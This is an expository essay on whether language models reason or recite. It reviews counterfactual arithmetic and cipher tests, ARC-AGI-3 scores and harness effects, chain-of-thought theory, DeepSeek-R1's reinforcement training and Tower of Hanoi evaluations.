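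Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 added perfectly in base ten. It got 82 percent right in base eight and 63 percent in base sixteen, both of which programmers often use, but only 23 percent in base nine and 38 percent in base eleven, which are closer to ten. Practice with a base therefore seems to matter more than its similarity to base ten.

GPT-4 could still have had a general method despite these scores. The base-ten answer was wrong for every base-nine sum in the test, so a habit of adding in base ten can't explain the 39 percent it got right. Accuracy in base nine rose to 48 percent when the prompt included one worked example and to 88 percent with 16. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap with base ten remained, but it had shrunk from about 60 percentage points to 12. Much of the original failure therefore came from GPT-4 not using a procedure it could follow after seeing examples.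 Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist, and that models which did well on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones.

### Answers that sound right

A system trained to predict text should do better on common tasks and common answers, even when frequency has no bearing on what is correct. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from how language models learn and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding the message requires moving every letter back by the same number of places.

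Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common in internet text than ciphers that shift by 12, although neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2.

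GPT-4's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is, as well as on the rule. It decoded 51 percent of messages when the decoded text was probable English and 13 percent when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't. An unfamiliar rule can't explain these gaps, because the rule was the same in both cases.

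A model that prefers probable answers may still be doing some real decoding. Suppose the letters favour the correct but unusual word by 4 to 1, while experience of English favours a common word by 100 to 1. Together they favour the common word by 25 to 1, so the model writes it. People read bad handwriting in much the same way. If the model decoded each letter reliably, the evidence from the letters would be so strong that the expectation would hardly matter. The preference therefore suggests that the model's decoding procedure is unreliable, but doesn't prove that it has none.

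Writing out a chain of thought reduces the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable, which suggests that those messages were harder for it to decode.

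### School problems with new numbers

A model that has memorized a word problem should fail when the numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Models generally did worse when only the numbers changed, and the same model's score could vary noticeably between sets of numbers.

Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer did more harm, lowering some models' accuracy by up to 65 percent. In one problem about picking kiwis, the extra sentence mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. This looks like a heuristic from schoolbooks, where nearly every number in a question is needed. It could also be a reasonable misreading, since a person might assume that the size was mentioned for a reason. Researchers can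 test which explanation is right by telling the model that the question may contain irrelevant details. A model that had only misjudged the purpose of the sentence should then ignore it.

### Longer problems

A transformer runs a fixed number of steps for each token, so a method that works on short problems may need more steps than the model can run on long ones. Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on short versions of tasks such as deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. The models did poorly on longer versions, and larger models generalized no better. Results were much better when the prompt included a few examples and a pretrained model wrote out its intermediate steps, which can let it repeat an operation as a loop would.

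Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks transformers can learn to do at greater lengths. They used a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can easily do. They conjectured that a transformer tends to learn a method that works at every length if a short program in this language can solve the task at every length. Copying a list in which no item repeats has such a program, because the network can find the last item it wrote and copy the one after it. If items repeat, it may find the wrong occurrence.

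Addition in its usual form has no equally simple program. A model writes the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The sum 4,999 + 5,000 begins with a 9 and 4,999 + 5,001 begins with a 1, so even the first digit can depend on the last. The model must also match digits in the same column. Zhou and colleagues got models to generalize to much longer numbers by writing the answer backwards and giving digits in the same column the same label.

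McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built the labels into the network. A transformer normally receives a code for each token's position in the whole text, which doesn't directly indicate which digits belong in the same column. They instead gave each digit a code for its place within its own number, and wrote numbers with the units first. During training they started the count at a random value, so the network was trained on codes for high places even though the numbers were short. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their networks added 100-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy.

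Memorized sums can't extend that far, and the network had learned something very like column addition. But the researchers had supplied part of the procedure by marking which digits to line up. The method also works only within the range of codes they chose for training.

### Multiplication from matched fragments

To multiply 147 by 26 on paper, one works out 147 × 6 = 882 and 147 × 20 = 2,940, then adds them to get 3,822. A model that had often seen 147 × 6 could reuse that result and still be unable to multiply unfamiliar numbers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) examined whether transformers rely on this kind of reuse by representing each multiplication as a graph of its intermediate steps and checking which parts of the graph had occurred in training.

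Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. After further training on a very large number of multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Correct answers were more common when larger parts of the computation had appeared in training. Models could also get some digits right in a wrong answer, such as the last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The researchers conclude that transformers match fragments of computations they have seen instead of learning the whole procedure.

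Column multiplication also relies on fragments, the single-digit products that children memorize. There are so few of these that any model's training data will include them all, so familiarity with them can't explain why some problems are easier than others. The link between success and familiarity with larger pieces is therefore good evidence for matching. Failure on larger numbers is weaker evidence, because even a correct procedure fails more often when it has more steps, as with Cyc's long chains of argument.

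To allow for this, researchers can estimate the error rate on short problems and check whether it predicts the results on longer ones. GPT-4's scores in Wu and colleagues make a rough test possible. In base nine, GPT-4 got 38.6 percent of two-digit sums right. If its error rate per column were constant, it would get 24 percent of three-digit sums and 15 percent of four-digit sums right. It actually got 32 percent and 14.6 percent. In base ten, the same method predicts 96 percent for four digits, but GPT-4 scored only 83. Its accuracy on short base-ten sums may therefore have depended partly on answers or rules that didn't extend to longer ones.

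### Altered tasks in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers has not eliminated these failures. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained this way on problems based on invented rules that contradict fact. Accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the one with 3 billion. The models' chains of thought indicated that they often recited the familiar rule instead of applying the new one.

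Reinforcement can still produce more robust methods than imitation. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on stories that require working out what a character thinks or wants, then made tiny edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Models trained to imitate example answers lost 17 and 14 percentage points on two tests, while models trained by reinforcement lost 8 and 5. Most of the remaining errors involved edits that made the right answer ambiguous. However, the edits changed a fact in the story but not the ordinary rules of human behaviour, so they were probably easier to handle than an invented rule.

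Some problems also require a model to work out something the question doesn't state. Suppose a shop took 20 dollars by selling apples for 2 dollars each, and the question is how much it would have taken at 3 dollars each. The model must first infer that the shop sold ten apples. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that changing the number base never tests this ability, because the prompt provides everything the model needs. On altered school problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent when it only had to recalculate and 68.6 percent when it had to infer a hidden value first. For Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 95.1 and 82.2 percent. Part of each gap is due to the extra step that inferring the value adds.

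These models are smaller or older than the best systems of 2026, whose developers have much larger budgets for reinforcement learning. The strongest evidence about those newer systems comes from tasks in which every rule is new, rather than from familiar tasks with one rule changed.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks so that practice would help as little as possible. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest benchmark, reports that language models that didn't reason before answering still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows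 past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation built from scratch. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only things like objects that move and collide. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

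To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This test applies the idea of description length, since a large saving would mean that one shared procedure covered most of both games.

If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

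$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a limit slightly above the human level. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent. A score near zero can therefore hide some solved levels. The foundation's statement that people can solve every game also needs care, because a game qualified if at least two of ten testers completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the 25 public games, which are easier than the others.

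When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 percent. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, before ARC Prize revised its scoring in April.) In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent on the same games with different software around the model.

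### One model, two scores

A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model, sends the model's actions back to the game and determines what information the model retains. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and its private reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and, when the record gets too long, replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction.

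OpenAI had already shown how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth.

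| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | official | private | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, reasoning kept | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | official | private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | private | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent because the two models used different harnesses. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Even at that setting, the model may have written out some of its working in its replies, so the result doesn't show that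 it could play without doing so.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the harness adds. With a harness that researchers built around a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. That harness contained a strategy supplied by people, which didn't transfer. Memory settings, by contrast, contain no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all customers but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. On that view, Astra's 99.9 percent is a legitimate result, and its lower score partly measures how well it takes notes.

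Those notes are evidence about Astra's method. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, which recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which actions to take in what order. One note listed three changes to make in sequence to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a search program for a maze, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. A bag of heuristics for particular games would not produce this, because Astra had to discover each game's rules first. Astra seems to have a procedure for building and using a model of an unfamiliar game, at least in writing. The games are small and predictable and have definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

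### Is the changed task simply harder?

People slow down and make mistakes in base nine too. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could probably do such tasks given enough time, but they did not test anyone. The proper control is to give people the same problems, with and without a time limit, and compare how much their accuracy drops. ARC Prize did something similar when it tested about 500 members of the public on its games.

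Another control compares the changed task with a usual task that is at least as hard. GPT-4 got 83 percent of four-digit sums right in base ten but 39 percent of two-digit sums in base nine. The four-digit sums have twice as many columns, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. McCoy and colleagues' ciphers are even more closely matched, because moving a letter back 12 places is no harder than moving it back 13.

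A model can also fail because of the test's format. Wu and colleagues left PaLM-2 out of the program-running task because its 1,024-token output limit cut off most of its answers. Critics argued that a later test, which used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, had a similar problem. Researchers can avoid this by checking that a complete correct answer fits within the limit, marking the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and repeating the test in another format. Even then, a model may represent the problem correctly and fail at a later stage, which only an examination of its internal activity can reveal. For example, a taxi model with an accurate map lost its position because of noise.

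### Can practice cover the variants?

Success on an altered task may not show that a model has a general procedure. A model with separate rules for each base from 2 to 16 would pass a test of addition in base 9 without having a method that works in any base. Developers can now produce such coverage automatically by having a model invent new tasks of a certain type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, the paper cites a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

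For this reason the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. A model therefore can't memorize them, but it may still have practised on similar games. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format became public, and ARC Prize credits its score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. GPT-6 Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to its score.

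Even chess masters are weaker outside the openings they know, and people also reason better about familiar material. This evidence doesn't support the sharp distinction in the foundation's paper, which claims that models can reason only where they have enough knowledge, while human reasoning is not tied to any domain. The important measure is how much performance falls as tasks become less familiar, which a single unfamiliar task can't show.

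Researchers can make practice less useful by choosing the changed rule at random from a set too large for training to cover. For example, they could replace the table of single-digit sums with one that assigns an arbitrary digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits, put the table in the prompt, and ask the model to combine two long numbers column by column. There are 10<sup>100</sup> such tables, so no training set could contain a useful share of them, and ordinary addition would give the wrong digit about nine times out of ten. To test whether the model's procedure also extends to longer inputs, they would lengthen the numbers and check whether the error rate for each column stayed the same.

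## Reasoning models: many quick steps in sequence

GPT-6 Astra did much better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved its earlier reasoning. Like other leading systems of 2026, it is a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Each token in the chain comes from one quick pass through the network. A single pass may well rely on narrow rules, as in the arithmetic experiments, but a chain consists of thousands of passes in sequence, and each can use the output of earlier ones.

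### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as the first with the third, then the second with the fifth. A person can find the final order by updating it after each swap. A transformer that has to answer at once can't do this, because it reads the whole list in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

The model could take a shortcut by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs in one layer, merging the results in the next, and so on. If each round took one layer, ten layers would be enough for about 1,000 swaps and twenty for about a million. The limit therefore matters little for short lists, but any fixed number of layers is too few once the list is long enough. The same is true of finding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows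 that transformers can solve this problem if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Widening the layers instead would probably require an impractical number of neurons.

The problems that a transformer can solve in a single pass belong to a complexity class called TC<sup>0</sup>. It contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. Most specialists believe that the cups and one-way streets problems lie outside it, but nobody has proved this.

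Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from written steps. Their results, with a later refinement for very short chains from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, look like this:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
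| about $\log n$ | still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| about $n$ | also the cups, and anything else that needs a fixed number of states |
| about $n^2$ | also routes through one-way streets |
| any fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of $n$ |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To continue, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then looks back for the last symbol written there.

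These proofs assume slightly idealized transformers. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

### Multiplication with two small tables

To work out 734 × 68, a model can start by multiplying 734 by 8. It writes that 4 × 8 is 32, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 3. Next, 3 × 8 plus 3 is 27, which gives 7 and a carry of 2. Finally, 7 × 8 plus 2 is 58, so the first line is 5,872. The same steps with the 6 give 4,404, or 44,040 after a shift of one place. Adding the two lines column by column gives 49,912.

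Each multiplication step needs two digits and a carry from 0 to 8, so a table of 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 entries covers every case. The 200-entry adder then sums the partial products. Together, the two tables are enough to multiply numbers of any length. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes roughly a thousand lookups.

The written text serves as memory, because it holds the carries and the first line until the model needs them. It also provides the loop, because each new token starts another pass through the same network. The model still has to find the right digits and the latest carry at each step, which is one reason long problems are hard.

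In theory, multiplication doesn't require written steps. It is in TC<sup>0</sup>, so circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. When language models fail to multiply large numbers without them, it is probably because training didn't find such a circuit. Written steps help because the rules for each step are much easier to learn.

Intermediate steps also help with word problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on a model with 6 billion parameters. The model solved 20.6 percent of GSM8K's school math problems after training on full solutions, but only 5.2 percent after training to give the answer directly.

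### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

Most companies keep their training methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version, R1-Zero, started as a *base model*, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the answers. DeepSeek rewarded solutions for correct answers and for following the required format, but not for the quality of their reasoning.

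Training makes the tokens of better-than-average solutions more likely and those of worse ones less likely. The strength of the push for solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 solutions. Leaving aside the reward for format, suppose that 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87. If none is right, there is nothing to reinforce, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

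R1-Zero wrote over 5 million solutions during training. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew much longer, although training didn't reward length. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, both length and accuracy jumped.

During training, R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written. These words don't prove that the model is really checking its work, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, incorrectly described how it adds.

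R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added training on thousands of readable examples. It also had the model generate many solutions and trained on the good ones.

That last step resembles *expert iteration*, a method that Anthony, Tian and Barber described in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In a board game, a network quickly suggests moves, and a slower search looks ahead from them to find a better one. Training then teaches the network to suggest that better move without the search. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves. Chess players also often improve on their first idea by looking ahead, and practice may turn some of the moves they find this way into patterns they recognize at once.

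AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 for the network alone. The fast network had become strong, but it had not learned everything the search could do.

R1-Zero's training differs from expert iteration in two ways. The answer checker only picks out successful solutions and doesn't search for better ones, so the model has to find every improvement itself. The training also rewards any chain of reasoning that leads to the right answer, rather than compressing slow reasoning into a quick answer, and those chains became longer.

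### Does training add reasoning or select it?

Because reinforcement can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces, it may merely make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

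$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts will probably look incapable if tested once, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

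This could be due to lucky guesses, where wrong reasoning leads to the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the school problems that each model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to work because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

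Models trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought, a method called *distillation*, did better than their base models no matter how many attempts both were allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning only helps it make good use of those it already has.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that reinforcement can go further. Its method finds problems at the edge of the base model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement to consolidate what the model learned. This improved results on the first attempt and over 256 attempts. But the new reasoning may have come from the teacher, in which case the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation.

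*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, provides stronger evidence against a simple selection account. It compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, allowing both the same total number of tokens. The ordinary models did about as well on a standard mathematics benchmark when they used the tokens for more attempts, but the reasoning models kept an advantage on moderately difficult puzzles. The reasoning models' training had included more than reinforcement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement.

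Selection can also make a practically unsolvable problem routine, even if it adds no new steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. The model will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, it will solve the problem 82 percent of the time. The benchmarks in Yue and colleagues' study contained few problems of this kind, since the base models solved most of the benchmark problems within a feasible number of attempts. The results also don't show whether much more reinforcement would eventually take a model beyond its base.

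### Telling a base model when to check

Researchers can also test what training adds by supplying the missing part by hand. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used reasoning models' internal activity to sort the sentences in their reasoning chains into 5 to 15 kinds, which might include checking a result, backtracking or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activity that made the model write such sentences.

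They then let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which kind of step was due, and the researchers added the matching direction to the base model. These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Reasoning model | How it was trained | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model itself |
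|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | reinforcement | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | reinforcement | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill 8B | distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ 32B | both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for distilled models. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected 5 to 12 percent of tokens. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77 percent to 20–28 percent in the two models tested, so the timing of particular steps mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform.

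However, the steered model had a lot of help from the reasoning model, which checked every token and might intervene 100 times in a 1,000-token solution. The result shows that the base model can carry out the steps when the reasoning model selects which one comes next, but selecting the step may be most of the skill. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find the right directions.

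In a LessWrong post, Ward, Lin and colleagues report a related finding. They used a base model's activity to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model seems to have contained relevant information that only became connected to backtracking through further training.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looked for such changes in addition problems, where the correct carries are known. Probes could read the carries from Olmo-3-7B's activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. But attempts to change a carry inside the model mostly failed, and the best method produced the intended answer in 12.5 percent of cases. The carries are present in the model's activity, but nobody has shown that the model calculates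 with them in that form.

The written carries are easier to test. In the study, when the fully trained model could not look back at two consecutive pieces of its working, one that computed a carry and one that used it, the digit in that column changed more often than when two random pieces were hidden. Hiding only the piece that used the carry had little extra effect, perhaps because the model could still recover the carry from the piece before. This fits the idea that the text serves as memory, although hiding the pair also disrupted other digits.

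### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disc can never lie on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. If $M_n$ is the number of moves,

$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

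The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five discs, 1,023 with ten and over a million with twenty. The rule never changes, so the puzzle tests whether a model can keep following a procedure.

Shojaee and colleagues gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers conclude that the models had not developed problem-solving methods that generalize.

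*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the failures on the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 discs exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens, so failure at that size isn't evidence of poor reasoning. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the test counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

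These objections explain only part of the results. A solution for 12 discs fits within the limit, and most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short to keep them from becoming too long, and quotes output in which one model gives this reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, which would mean that practice matters more than solution length.

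Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would complete 77 percent of eight-disc puzzles but only 2 percent of twelve-disc ones. The observed fall was steeper. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95 percent of five-disc puzzles and its error rate per move stayed constant, it should have solved about two-thirds of eight-disc puzzles, but the solutions in its chains of thought were almost never right for puzzles with eight or more discs.

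It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but made a mistake before the fiftieth move with twelve. In the shortest solutions, the first 1,023 moves for twelve discs are the same as the full solution for ten, so a model that reliably followed the procedure would do equally well on both over those moves. Chance or an attempt to abbreviate the answer could have caused some of the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with steady use of one method.

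Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows the models can state the method, though they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing a procedure is also a different task from carrying out its thousands of steps.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a way to make the execution reliable. It assigns each move to a fresh run of a language model, which has to handle only that one step. Several runs vote on the move until one option is ahead by $k$ votes. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right move wins with probability

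$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of four votes, a wrong move would win about once in 96 million steps. The system solved the twenty-disc puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error, so the models could do the individual steps very reliably. But the researchers divided up the task and built the loop, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep such a loop going on its own.

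### Research mathematics in 2026

Newer models have made much greater progress on problems where nobody supplies the steps. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after a review addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set. The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, but faulty problems can't account for most of such a large rise.

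Failures of 2025 models on school problems and puzzles are therefore a poor guide to what reasoning models can achieve, though they remain useful evidence about how those models worked. We can't tell from Astra's score how it works, because the test checks only the final answer. It might apply general methods of proof, combine a large stock of known techniques, or try many approaches and discard most of them. To run the tests that Yue and Venhoff and their colleagues used, researchers would need Astra's base model and access to its internal activity, neither of which is public.

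### Rules in a loop

Each step in a reasoning model's chain uses the results of earlier ones, so the steps have an order. The chain is therefore more than a bag of heuristics in the strict sense, even if each pass consists of narrow rules.

In the multiplication example, a fixed procedure determines the next step. A reasoning model must choose whether to continue, check, start again or divide the problem, and it chooses with the same network that performs the steps. Venhoff and colleagues call the learned choice a heuristic because it depends on recognizing when a certain kind of step tends to help. On this account, heuristics both choose the steps and carry them out, while the text holds the intermediate results. The chain can be as long as memory allows, but nothing guarantees a correct answer, as the Tower of Hanoi results show.

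This can amount to unified reasoning if the same choices guide the model across many kinds of task. Proposing an approach, testing it and going back is useful in mathematics, programming and planning, and it comes close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues worry about. R1-Zero improved at mathematics, competition programming and graduate-level science, which is consistent with shared control. This is weak evidence, because the model had practised programming directly and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes the sources of its training data as unknown. The kinds of step that Venhoff and colleagues found were also biased towards mathematics and were tested only on mathematics.

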